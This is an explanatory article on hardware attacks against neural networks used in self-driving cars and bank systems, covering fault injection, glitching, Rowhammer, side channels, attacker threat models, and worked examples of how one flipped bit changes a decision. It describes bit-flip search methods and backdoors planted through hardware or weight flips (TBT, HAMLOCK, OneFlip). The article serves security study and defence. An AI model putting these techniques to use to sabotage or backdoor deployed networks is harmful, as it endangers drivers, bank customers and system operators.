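# Hardware attacks on the neural networks used in self-driving cars and banks

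## What does it mean to attack the hardware that runs a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from stored numbers, called weights, rather than written rules. Engineers set the weights in training by running the program on many examples and adjusting them until the outputs are right. Running the finished network on new input is called inference. Carmakers use networks to find pedestrians and read signs in camera images. Banks use them to score payments and loan applications, and to check that a face matches an identity document. All of these networks run on physical chips. In a hardware attack, the attacker uses the chip to try to change or steal what the network computes, and does not need to alter the software or the input, such as the picture or payment.

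In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) describe how a network for a small device is typically trained on a large server, compressed, and then run on the device without calling the cloud. Their examples include vehicle and pedestrian detection. Running the network on the device keeps data local and answers fast, but it also gives whoever holds the device physical access to the chip. A bank's network more often runs in a data centre, where an attacker may never reach the hardware.

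### One payment, step by step

Take a toy network that scores a card payment. Two numbers go in: the amount, scaled to 0.5, and the distance from the cardholder's home, scaled to 0.8. The first unit of the network, a neuron, has one weight for each input, here 2 and 3, and a fixed offset called a bias, here −1. The chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds everything up:

0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 2.4

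It then applies an activation function. A very common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so 2.4 stays 2.4. An intermediate value like this is called an activation. The last layer turns it into two scores, one for "fraud" (the activation itself, 2.4) and one for "genuine" (3 minus the activation, 0.6). Because the fraud score is larger, the bank's software blocks the payment. A network that finds pedestrians does the same multiplying and adding, but with millions of weights in many layers.

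These numbers are held in different parts of the machine. When the power is off, the weights are in storage, often flash memory. A larger computer copies them into its working memory before inference, but a small microcontroller may read them straight from flash. When the processor multiplies a weight by an input, it holds both in registers, the few slots for numbers it is working on. Activations stay in memory on the chip if they fit. Otherwise they go to external memory, as Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019) note in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, and travel over wires on the circuit board.

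Many machines do the multiplying on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run networks fast. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most familiar kind. Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, also list custom designs such as Google's TPU and Tesla's Hardware 3, which have multipliers, adders and activation functions built into the circuitry. In their view, these accelerators are about as vulnerable to faults while running as ordinary processors are, because they use the same silicon logic and memory.

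### Disturbing, altering, observing

An attacker can disturb the computation while it runs. Suppose a fault sets the activation of 2.4 in the toy network to zero. The fraud score falls to 0, the genuine score rises to 3, and the payment goes through. The network scores the next payment correctly because nothing in storage has changed. A fault can also disrupt the program's instructions. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, notes that electrical disturbances can make a processor skip instructions that matter for security. In a network, the skipped instruction might be the one that applies the activation function, or the one that sends the processor back through the loop for the next multiplication.

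Altering a stored value has a longer effect. In a simple encoding, memory holds the weight 3 as the binary digits 11. If a bit flip (a change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0) hits the first digit, the weight becomes 01, which is 1. The neuron's sum drops to 0.8, below the 2.2 for "genuine", so the payment passes. The wrong weight also distorts every later score until the machine reloads a clean copy.

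Engineers call both of these fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it computes or stores something wrong. Tajik and Ganji divide the two by the part of the neuron under attack. Changing weights requires a fault in memory, while disrupting multipliers, adders and activation functions usually requires a fault in timing. But some attacks don't fit this division neatly. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* that some experimenters have corrupted weights on their way from flash to the processor. Such a fault can leave the network running on wrong numbers while the stored copy stays intact.

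Some attacks only observe the chip and change nothing. A chip's power use, electromagnetic emission and running time vary slightly with the work it is doing, so measuring them can reveal information about that work. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel. Isakov and colleagues cite experiments that used such leaks to recover a network's structure, its weights or a user's private input. What an attacker reads can also help them tamper with the network. For example, one method that Tajik and Ganji describe for finding the most damaging bits to flip requires full access to the weights.

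### How a disturbance gets into a chip

Most of the physical methods exploit timing. A digital chip works in steps paced by a clock signal. Between ticks, signals pass through logic gates, and at each tick, small storage elements capture whatever has arrived. If a signal arrives late, the chip captures a wrong value and uses it in later steps.

Voltage glitching disturbs the chip's power supply very briefly, which slows signals down so that they arrive late. A clock glitch has the same effect because it makes a clock tick come too early. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to fault injection for newcomers, treats the two as functionally the same because experiments found that they produce identical faults. The attacker normally needs to reach the board's power or clock lines but doesn't have to open the chip's package. Voltage glitches are hard to aim at one part of the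 chip because the supply voltage feeds all of it. Some processors let software adjust their voltage, and Liu and colleagues point out that this makes remote attacks possible.

In electromagnetic fault injection, a small coil held close to the chip emits a short, strong pulse. The pulse induces a voltage in nearby circuitry, so its effect is local, but it cannot target a single transistor. The attacker does not need to open the chip's package or modify the board. Researchers think the resulting faults occur because the pulse delays signals or because it disturbs the step that captures them, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which both seem to happen together.

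To attack a chip with a laser, the attacker has to open its package so that light reaches the silicon. The light makes transistors conduct when they shouldn't. In *Optical Fault Induction Attacks*, Skorobogatov and Anderson did this with a second-hand camera flashgun that cost $30, and they developed techniques to set or clear any single bit of a microcontroller's working memory. Modern precision equipment costs more. From retail prices and published experiments, Liu and colleagues estimate $500 to more than $50,000 for laser equipment, $4,000 to more than $10,000 for electromagnetic equipment, and $50 to $600 for glitching tools. Rowhammer needs no physical access, because ordinary software can flip bits in memory by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows.

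Computers already have some protection against corrupted data and tampered software. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores a few extra bits with each block of memory, calculated from the data in the block. When the processor reads the block back, the memory hardware repeats the calculation, and a mismatch reveals an error. A common scheme repairs one wrong bit and detects two. Secure boot checks at start-up that the software about to run has a valid digital signature from its maker. In remote attestation, the machine produces a cryptographically signed statement of what hardware and software it is running, so that a bank, for example, can check a server before sending it customer data. These protections all have gaps. ECC in memory can't detect a wrong result from a multiplier circuit. Secure boot and attestation check what the machine has loaded, which a glitch an hour later doesn't change,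 so they won't detect the glitch. Secure boot is also a computation on a chip, and Liu and colleagues list bypassing it among the established uses of fault injection.

### The same wrong answer from other causes

Hommes and colleagues say that a well-aimed hardware fault could, for example, make a car's computer read a stop sign as a speed limit. The same error could also happen without a hardware fault.

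A network may misread a road sign because an attacker has altered the sign. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example, and the change can be too slight for a person to notice. The chip still carries out every multiplication correctly, and the weakness lies in what the network learned. Such attacks make up roughly a third of the attack literature that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, so much of what people read about "attacks on AI" does not involve faulty hardware. An altered image also has to survive the camera and any filtering before it reaches the network, while a fault in the chip enters after those steps. Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, found that a simple smoothing filter greatly weakened all the adversarial examples they tried.

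The attacker may instead have targeted the sensor. Dazzling a camera with bright light or sending a radar false echoes makes the measurement wrong, while the network and chip both work as designed. The terms can be confusing because attacks on sensors and attacks on chips can both use lasers, aimed at a camera on a moving car or at a bare chip on a laboratory bench. The categories can also overlap, as when Khalid and colleagues consider a compromised camera that adds adversarial noise to its own pictures.

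A chip can also go wrong without anyone intending it. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Guide to Fault Attacks*, Bar-El, Choukri and colleagues (2004) write that engineers noticed in the 1970s that radioactive particles caused errors in chips, and that the aerospace industry took up the problem. Liu and colleagues cite an early report of four such errors in 17 years of satellite operation. They also mention a voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes after a cosmic ray struck it. Because 4,096 is 2 to the twelfth power, one flipped bit can add exactly that number to a total. Ageing, heat and manufacturing variation cause errors too. Protecting people from such malfunctions is called functional safety, a discipline separate from security.

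A low failure rate in radiation tests is weak evidence that a network is safe against an attacker, even though accidents and attacks can produce the same wrong bit. Networks do tolerate some random error because their computation is spread over many weights. Tajik and Ganji warn that this tolerance depends on the network's size, architecture and training, and that small networks may not have it at all. Isakov and colleagues report that even networks that tolerate random disturbances are highly susceptible to deliberately chosen bit flips.

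### From secret keys to wrong decisions

Fault attacks began with cryptography, and the founding example is short enough to give in full. RSA, a widely used scheme for digital signatures, depends on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who finds the primes can forge signatures. Many implementations compute a signature in two halves, one using p and one using q, and then combine them, which is about four times faster than doing it in one piece. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, an expanded version of a 1997 paper, asked what happens if a fault spoils only the p half. The faulty signature Ŝ then differs from the correct signature S by a multiple of q that is not a multiple of p. Hence

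gcd(S − Ŝ, N) = q,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which any computer finds quickly. With p = 5 and q = 7, N is 35. If the correct signature is 17 and the faulty one 24, the difference is 7, and the greatest common divisor of 7 and 35 is 7, one of the secret primes. The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra then showed that an attacker who knows the message can manage with the faulty signature alone.

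This argument holds whatever the error is and whatever caused it, so an attacker can use the result by waiting for a computer to make a mistake on its own. Boneh and colleagues nevertheless called their attacks theoretical and said they knew of no published physical experiments. In *Improved Differential Fault Analysis*, however, Anderson and Kuhn said that attacks on real smartcards had already used their kind of fault. They also presented an attack on the DES cipher that needed fewer than ten faulty outputs, where an earlier one had needed 200. Side-channel attacks also came from cryptography. Paul Kocher had shown before the RSA result that precise timing of a device's operations could reveal its key, and he and colleagues later showed the same for power consumption.

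Researchers then applied these techniques to neural networks, where the usual goal became making the network give a wrong answer. A laser experiment in 2018 was among the first physical demonstrations. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier entries on physical fault attacks against networks, of which 15 aimed to cause this kind of misclassification and two aimed to extract the model. All 17 used microcontrollers, reprogrammable chips or a plug-in accelerator stick, which are quite different from the computers in a car or a bank's data centre.

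A successful attack on a neural network also differs from one on a cryptographic chip. The chip usually has only its key to protect, and its design can be public. Tajik and Ganji observe that a network's structure is itself worth stealing, and that its weights and training data may be too. A stolen RSA key must be exactly right, whereas a copied network can give the same outputs even if its weights are slightly wrong. Timing matters more when sabotaging a network than when stealing a key. One lucky fault at any time can permanently expose a key, but a fault meant to make a car miss a stop sign must occur as the sign comes into view, or last until it does.

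Errors caused by an attack are also harder to detect in a neural network's output than in a digital signature. The simplest remedy that Boneh and colleagues propose is for the device to check its result before releasing it. The device can easily check a signature with the public key, but there is no such test for a fraud score. Unless something else repeats or checks the calculation, a wrong score from a glitched chip looks like an ordinary mistake that any network might make.

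## Who could reach the hardware, and what would they want?

A hardware attack requires someone who can get at the chip and has a reason to disturb it, such as getting a fraudulent payment approved. Security engineers set out these conditions in a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can do. Attackers may want to cause a wrong decision or an outage, copy the model or private data, or use a function they haven't paid for.

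Attackers' access varies just as much. *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into four classes of increasing power. The weakest can only use the system over a network. The second class has administrator rights, the third can run its own programs on the same hardware or read that hardware's performance counters, and the fourth can handle the machine itself. This ranking doesn't account for how many machines an attacker can reach. A car's owner, for example, has complete access to that car but none to the others.

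### Owners, thieves and repair shops

Tajik and Ganji point out that a private buyer or a rival manufacturer who buys a car has unlimited time to attack the accelerator chip that runs its neural network. These attackers may know little about the network at first, but they can run it as often as they like and measure the chip while it works. A private owner might have a cheap glitching tool, while a rival might have a laboratory. Neither has much reason to make the car miss a stop sign. The rival probably wants to copy the network, which saves the expense of collecting driving data and training on it. The private owner is more likely to want a function that the maker sells separately, and researchers have unlocked such functions in a Tesla by attacking its hardware.

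The owner of a phone may well want a wrong decision. Suppose a bank's app uses the phone's own chip to compare the customer's face with an identity document. An impostor opening an account gains from a false match and has physical access to that chip.

A thief has the same physical access as an owner, but usually less time and only one device to experiment on. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. This thief can show the camera anything, so a hardware fault is only one of several options. Tajik and Ganji mention another target, the face and fingerprint data that a phone stores for comparison.

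A passer-by may have only a few minutes with a parked car or a cash machine. To glitch the chip, they would have to get through the bodywork or casing, then either stay until the network made the decision they wanted to spoil or leave a device behind.

A repair shop can reach the hardware more easily. It has the owner's permission to open the car, it already has diagnostic equipment, and it hands the car back. A dishonest mechanic could leave a change that takes effect weeks later, while someone else is driving. Perhaps more often, the owner would pay the mechanic to unlock something.

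### Insiders, cloud operators and other customers

An insider at a bank or carmaker may already know the network's structure and weights. An administrator who can copy the weights file doesn't need to measure a chip's power use, so hardware attacks mostly suit insiders without software access, such as a technician who services the servers but has no login. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes Attack, in which someone with physical access to a GPU extracts an entire network from the unencrypted traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

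A cloud operator can have both kinds of access on many machines. It controls the software that divides each machine among customers, and its staff can touch the hardware. A bank that rents computers must trust the operator or use confidential computing, which runs code in encrypted, isolated memory that the operator is not supposed to read. A rogue employee or an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems is a more plausible attacker than the company itself, which would risk its business by sabotaging a customer.

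Another customer of the same operator can't touch the machine but may be able to run programs on the same chip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) assumes an attacker with ordinary user rights who takes turns with the victim on a GPU. The attacker looks for weak spots in their own share of the memory, moves the victim's data into them, and then flips bits by Rowhammer. This works only if both customers' data are in the same memory bank and ECC is off. The attacker in *GPUBreach* (2026) is more ambitious and alters the tables that control access to GPU memory in order to steal data or take over the whole computer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) drops the condition that ECC is off and adds causing an outage to the attacker's possible aims.

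The victim may not control whether ECC is on. *GPUHammer* reports that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn it off, and the provider of the cloud GPUs tested for *GPUThor* gave no option to turn it on. The attack also needs GDDR6 memory and a GPU that strangers share without hardware partitions, so this attacker can't reach a bank that rents whole GPUs. EGI SVG (2026), the software vulnerability group of a European federation of research computing centres, therefore advises its sites to avoid sharing GPUs between customers.

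Customers can also share an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. *Deep-Dup* (2020) describes an attacker who rents part of such a chip next to the victim's network. The attacker also buys the victim's prediction service, and so sees the model's outputs and learns something about the model. The attacker's circuit isn't directly connected to the victim's, but Tajik and Ganji explain that the two circuits share a power supply, so one can cause faults in the other by making the voltage drop.

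### Suppliers who alter the product

A supplier can tamper with a chip or a network before the buyer uses it. A hardware Trojan is malicious circuitry hidden in a chip. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes this threat from fault injection by timing, because an attacker inserts a Trojan in the supply chain but injects faults once the chip is in use.

*A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes a neural network passing from outside trainers to outside hardware designers, and treats any untrusted firm along the way as a possible source of Trojans. The trainers have the weights and the training data. The hardware designers know the architecture and the dimensions of the data passing between layers, which an outsider would have to work out or steal.

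Testing the network before sending it to the chipmaker may not prevent an attack. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), a malicious manufacturer splits a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger, between the network and the chip. The network passes inspection when tested alone and misbehaves only on the altered hardware. The threat model covers both buyers who start from someone else's network and buyers who train their own.

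Many companies start from a model that someone else built. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 48.1% said they took models from third parties and trained them further, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Tampering with a model that others download is also much cheaper than altering a chip, which requires access to its design or manufacture. A chip Trojan therefore seems most likely to interest a state or a very well-funded rival.

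| Attacker | Access | Knowledge and equipment | Likely aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or rival buyer | Full, for years | Little knowledge at first; cheap tools up to a laboratory | Copy the model, unlock a function; on a phone, a false match |
| Thief or passer-by | One device; minutes for a passer-by | Little knowledge, portable tools | Unlock the device, steal data, cause damage |
| Repair shop | Full, for hours or days | Knows the board; diagnostic tools | Unlock a function, leave a lasting change |
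| Insider | Administrator rights, physical access or both | Often knows the model; employer's equipment | Steal the model, cause wrong decisions |
| Cloud operator | Control of the machine and its software | Can inspect much of what runs there, unless protected | Steal models or data |
| Customer on a shared chip | Own programs only | Knows the chip, usually not the weights; no special equipment | Wrong decisions, outage, takeover |
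| Supplier | Before delivery | Knows the design; factory or design tools | Backdoor, theft of the model |

### Cars and banks compared

A carmaker loses physical control of a car's computers once it sells the car. They then spend years in driveways and garages with people the carmaker doesn't know. Anyone can also buy identical boards from scrapped cars. Fault injection takes trial and error and can destroy the chip, so it helps an attacker a lot to practise on spare boards before touching the target car.

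A bank's data centres are guarded, but attackers can more easily reach payment terminals in shops, customers' phones, and cash machines, which criminals already attack. An attacker who opens a terminal gets only what the bank has put in it. If the fraud-detection network runs in the data centre, the attacker can't steal its weights or flip bits in them by opening a terminal.

The sectors also differ in how often the same person has both access to the hardware and a motive to attack it. The person with the most access to a car normally rides in it and wants it to drive properly. Someone who wants it to crash has to reach another person's car. Many people would profit from a wrong decision by a bank's network, but most of them have no physical access to the chip that runs it. The exception is a phone that checks its own user's identity, because the user can have both access and a motive.

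### Why not something easier?

The main objection is that attackers have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues made this point about adversarial examples, and it applies with more force to hardware. Subtly altering a stop sign takes effort and expertise, and may still fail to fool a real car. Anyone can knock the sign over, which works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. Likewise, an attacker who wants an outage can cut a cable, and a fraudster can keep adjusting payments until one gets past the model. Grosse and colleagues found that 34.6% of their respondents had a model that outsiders could attack through its inputs without seeing its weights. Only 4.8% of the sample worked in finance and insurance, so the figure is at best a rough guide to banks.

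Even someone holding the device may have a simpler method than a glitch, because many boards have a debug port that engineers use to read or load memory. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rated attacks on very small devices using a standard severity scale that runs up to 10. Rewriting memory through a badly protected port scored 6.1, and fault injection scored 5.7. The two ratings differ only in complexity, which is low for the port and high for the fault. Huckelberry and colleagues also say that fault injection calls for "nation-state level tooling". That is hard to reconcile with the cheap glitching tools that Liu and colleagues priced, though it may be true of the most precise laser work. Secure boot can block altered software, in which case an attacker may find it worthwhile to defeat secure boot with a fault.

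Some of the easier attacks are less reliable than they sound. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), researchers attached altered, printed stop signs to a real one and drove towards it several times. The detector rarely misread them, because the distance and angle kept changing. This suggests that subtle alterations are unreliable, but it doesn't apply to knocking the sign over. However, Gilmer and colleagues observe that self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows them over. A car that copes by using a map, for instance, might also handle a hardware fault that hid the sign from its network.

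Defenders of hardware research can answer this objection in several ways. One is that a faulty chip is much less conspicuous than a flattened sign. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated single bit flips in memory that a language model reuses for many requests. The resulting wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes, so the paper recommends checking the memory instead of monitoring the outputs. But on one set of trivia questions, a flip spoiled only about 3 in every 1,000 answers that had been correct, and the attacker couldn't choose which. Such an attack might quietly degrade a service, but it wouldn't get a particular payment approved.

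Insiders, suppliers and customers on shared chips have reason to hide an attack, because they could lose their access if anyone noticed it. A car owner working in their own garage has less reason to hide one, and a vandal has hardly any.

Altered weights remain after the attacker leaves, and a hardware Trojan stays for the life of the chip. This suits a repair shop, an insider or a supplier, who can make the change and be elsewhere when it takes effect. A voltage glitch ends almost at once, so it doesn't offer a passer-by this advantage.

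An attack might also be reusable across a fleet. A secret key or a set of weights taken from one car may be valid in thousands of others, although a glitch affects only the car it is used on. An attacker who has the weights can design misleading signs on their own computer, so the hardware attack becomes preparation for the easier attack with signs. This reason for attacking the hardware applies to owners and rivals who have scrap boards to practise on, and to a supplier, whose Trojan can be in every chip of a batch.

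Finally, how easy an attack is depends on where the attacker is. A customer who rents time on a GPU from another country can't cut its cable. But *GPUThor*, by Lin and colleagues, shows that such a customer can cause memory errors that ECC detects but can't repair. The GPU then stops all work until someone resets it, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. None of these replies convincingly answers the objection in the case of a passer-by who wants to cause a crash or an outage.

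### How much does the attacker know?

Published attacks also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the network. In the black-box setting, as Gilmer and colleagues define it, the attacker can submit inputs and see the answers but knows nothing of the internals. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, but papers define "everything" differently, so two white-box results may rest on different assumptions. *Deep-Dup* lists the architecture, the weights, some test data and the gradients, which indicate how strongly the network's error depends on each weight. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) adds complete knowledge of the training data.

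An attacker who knows the whole model can do far more damage with bit flips than one who flips bits blindly, because they can pick out the most damaging bits. A successful white-box experiment, which assumes this full knowledge, is therefore good evidence of what an insider or a supplier could do, but weak evidence of what a stranger on a shared GPU could do. But a defence that holds against someone who knows the whole model should also hold against someone who knows less, because the stronger attacker could always use the weaker one's methods.

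Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. Only 7.7% of their respondents said that the public could access the model itself, and 75.5% said that outsiders had no access to it. But those answers describe the access that companies allow. An owner who reads the weights out of a chip through a side channel gains white-box access to a model that was meant to be a black box. If a company fine-tuned a public model, an attacker can also download the original to learn the structure and starting weights of the company's version.

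Knowledge of the hardware is a separate assumption that is easy to overlook. The attacker in Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiment can't read the weights, but the simulation lets that attacker choose exactly which bit to flip within a randomly selected stored number. On a real GPU, an attacker can flip only the bits that are physically vulnerable. *GPUHammer* found eight of these in the four memory banks it tested. *GPUThor* has since found many thousands per bank, so assuming that the attacker can choose the bit is less far-fetched than it was in 2025.

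## How can one wrong bit change what a network decides?

An attacker who flips a bit in a stored weight may not change the network's decision. The effect depends on which bit it was, what the rest of the network does with the wrong number, and how close the decision already was. The toy example of the weight 3, stored as 11, is simpler than a real network, where weights are usually fractions. Chips store these mainly as floating-point numbers or as small integers, and a flip has very different effects in each format.

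### Two ways to store a weight

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. The 16-bit version, FP16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, give its value as

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × 1.m

Here s is the sign bit, e is the exponent bits read as a whole number, and the mantissa m supplies the digits after the point. The closest FP16 can get to a weight of 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2^−7, so e is 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping one bit at a time gives these results:

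| Bit flipped | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01000 | 0100011111 | 0.0100021 |
| Last mantissa bit | 0 | 01000 | 0100011110 | 0.0099945 |
| Sign bit | 1 | 01000 | 0100011111 | −0.0100021 |
| Second exponent bit | 0 | 00000 | 0100011111 | 0.0000171 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 | 11000 | 0100011111 | 655.5 |

The top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, which is 65,536. The last mantissa bit changes the weight by less than a thousandth of its value. The second exponent bit was already 1, and clearing it shrinks the weight almost to nothing. (When the exponent bits are all 0, the format replaces the leading 1 with a 0.)

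Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and trained weights typically lie between −1 and 1. Flipping that bit can therefore make almost any weight in a floating-point network enormous. The effect is even larger in the 32-bit format, FP32, which has eight exponent bits. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which becomes 1.25 × 2^125, or about 5 × 10^37.

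Small devices often use 8-bit integers (INT8) instead. Converting a network to such a format is called quantisation. Each weight becomes a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale, shared by many weights, to get back a fraction. With a scale of 0.005, the integer 20 stands for 0.10.

In the usual encoding, two's complement, the leftmost bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. The number 20 is 00010100. If the leftmost bit flips, the pattern becomes 10010100, which means −128 + 20 = −108, and the weight becomes −0.54. This flip changes the weight by 0.64 (128 steps), the most any single flip can change it here. The worst flip in the FP16 example changed it by 655.

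### From the weight to the decision

Suppose a payment network has a neuron with many inputs. One input is 0.5 and has the weight 0.01, so it adds 0.005 to the neuron's sum, and all the others together add 0.4. ReLU leaves the total of 0.405 unchanged. In the last layer, this neuron has a weight of 0.2 towards "fraud" and 0.3 towards "genuine", and the other neurons add 1.5 and 0.6. The bank blocks the payment, because the scores are

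fraud: 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.405 = 1.58
genuine: 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.405 = 0.72

If the top exponent bit flips, the neuron's total rises to about 328, and the scores become

fraud: 1.5 + 0.2 × 328 = 67.1
genuine: 0.6 + 0.3 × 328 = 99.0

The payment now goes through, and so does almost any other with that input well above zero, because the rest of the network contributes only a point or two, too little to offset a gap of 32. By contrast, flipping the last mantissa bit changes neither score before the sixth decimal place.

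The sign of the weight matters too. If the weight were −0.01, the same exponent flip would make it about −655 and the neuron's total about −327. ReLU would turn that total into 0, the scores would become 1.5 and 0.6, and the bank would still block the payment.

With the 8-bit weight in the same position, the weight adds 0.05 before the flip, and the neuron's total is 0.45. After the flip it subtracts 0.27, and the total is 0.13. The fraud score falls from 1.59 to 1.53 and the genuine score from 0.74 to 0.64, so the network still chooses "fraud". The flip shifts the difference between the scores by only 0.032 in favour of "fraud". It could change the outcome only for a payment whose genuine score was ahead by less than that.

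### Why most flips do nothing

Hong and colleagues measured how common damaging bits are by simulating flips in 19 image classifiers. In eight small networks that read handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and retested the network after each flip. Doing this for VGG16, a large network with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days. They therefore flipped only exponent bits in the medium-sized networks, and only the top exponent bit of 20,000 sampled weights in the largest networks.

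A weight counted as vulnerable if flipping a single bit in it could remove more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. In nearly all the networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Most of the networks (all 19, according to the paper's introduction) had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit removed over 90% of the accuracy. One exception supports the explanation about signs. In a digit-recognition network whose activation function lets negative values through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable, compared with 50% in an otherwise similar network that used ReLU.

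Each FP32 weight has 32 bits. If only the top exponent bit is damaging, and only in half the weights, a random flip has a 1 in 64 chance of doing serious harm. This rough estimate is probably a little low, since other exponent bits can do damage too. At those odds, a floating-point network is more likely than not to have suffered a damaging flip after about 45 random flips.

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same concentration in the exponent. They simulated bits permanently stuck at 0 or 1, one at a time, in the FP32 weights of a digit classifier and of Tiny YOLO, a small network that finds objects in photographs. They tested around 9,000 faults per layer, and every result they classed as unsafe came from an exponent bit. For Tiny YOLO, "unsafe" meant a different number of objects, a wrong label, or a shift of more than 5% in the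 position of the top-ranked object. In one photograph of several horses, the faulty network reported a single sheep. But they tested Tiny YOLO on only seven photographs, and the number of unsafe results varied a lot between photographs, so the experiment is better evidence of which bits matter than of how often a detector on the road would fail.

Even a large error may disappear before the output. ReLU can remove it, other layers keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, and many neurons carry overlapping information. Any error that remains changes the decision only if it changes which score is highest. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) collected estimates of how often one random, temporary fault changes a network's output. The rates were 0.12% and 0.09% for two driving networks, and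 from 0.1% to 1.6% for image classifiers. The 1.6% rate was for a network in FP32, and the same network in FP16 had a rate of 0.28%. The driving networks used a fixed-point format, which has no exponent, so floating-point versions might not have such low rates.

Yamamoto and Matsuura's figure for a language model, about 3 in 1,000, is in the same range. But all of these figures are for flips in intermediate values, and a flipped weight does damage for longer.

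Studies differ on which layers are most sensitive, probably because they tested different kinds of fault. Li and colleagues found that in two of their networks, faults in later layers were more likely to change the output. In Ruospo and colleagues' digit classifier, the early, convolutional layers produced about 50% more unsafe results than the later ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so one bad weight corrupts the result everywhere. A bad activation corrupts only one spot, and in Li and colleagues' two networks, a normalisation step then scales large values down before they reach later layers.

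Hong and colleagues also tested another way to limit large values, replacing ReLU with ReLU6, which never outputs more than 6. The share of vulnerable weights in one network fell from 47% to 3%. In the payment example, the neuron's output would be 6 instead of 328 and the scores would be 2.7 and 2.4, so the bank would still block the payment.

### Searching for the bits that matter

The weights of a quantised network have no exponent bits, so an attacker has to flip several bits and choose them well. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) presents a method for choosing them, called progressive bit search, which needs the weights and a small batch of sample inputs.

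The search first uses gradients to estimate how much flipping each bit would increase the network's error, and shortlists the most damaging bits in each layer. It then flips the shortlisted bits one layer at a time, measuring the actual error and undoing the flips before moving to the next layer. Next, it permanently flips the shortlisted bits in the layer where the error rose most. It repeats the process on the damaged network because the best next flip depends on the ones already made.

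The method needed 13 flips to cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 93 million weight bits, from 69.8% to 0.1%. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would achieve the same accuracy. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This result differs from the 1 in 64 estimate for FP32 because the number formats differ, and 100 random flips would probably ruin a floating-point network.

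All these flips were simulated. In real memory, only weak cells can flip, and each tends to flip in one direction. The search in *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore goes down a ranked list of damaging bits and skips any for which the victim's memory has no weak cell that is in the right position and flips in the right direction. This may leave an attacker with less damaging bits, so the 13 flips are best read as a low estimate for an attack on a real machine. Researchers have since produced damaging flips in the memory of real GPUs.

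### Wrong answers on demand

A network reduced to guessing is easy to notice, so a fraudster would rather have one that works normally for everyone else. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the model and can choose which bit to flip could make the network misjudge one particular input without much effect on overall accuracy. To do this, the attacker changes the search algorithm's goal to finding flips that raise the error on the chosen input or class and leave the rest unchanged.

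A backdoor also lets the attacker choose when the network makes a mistake, by adding a trigger to the input. In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 84 bits, out of 88 million in the weights, to insert a backdoor into a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. The network then assigned 92% of test images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Testing the network on ordinary images is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor.

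Eighty-four precise flips are hard to achieve in real memory, and later work reduced the number. Hommes and colleagues describe ProFlip, which needs fewer flips than *TBT*, and TrojViT, which extended the approach to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. OneFlip, published in 2025, needs only one flip, and Hommes and colleagues credit it with achieving a backdoor by Rowhammer.

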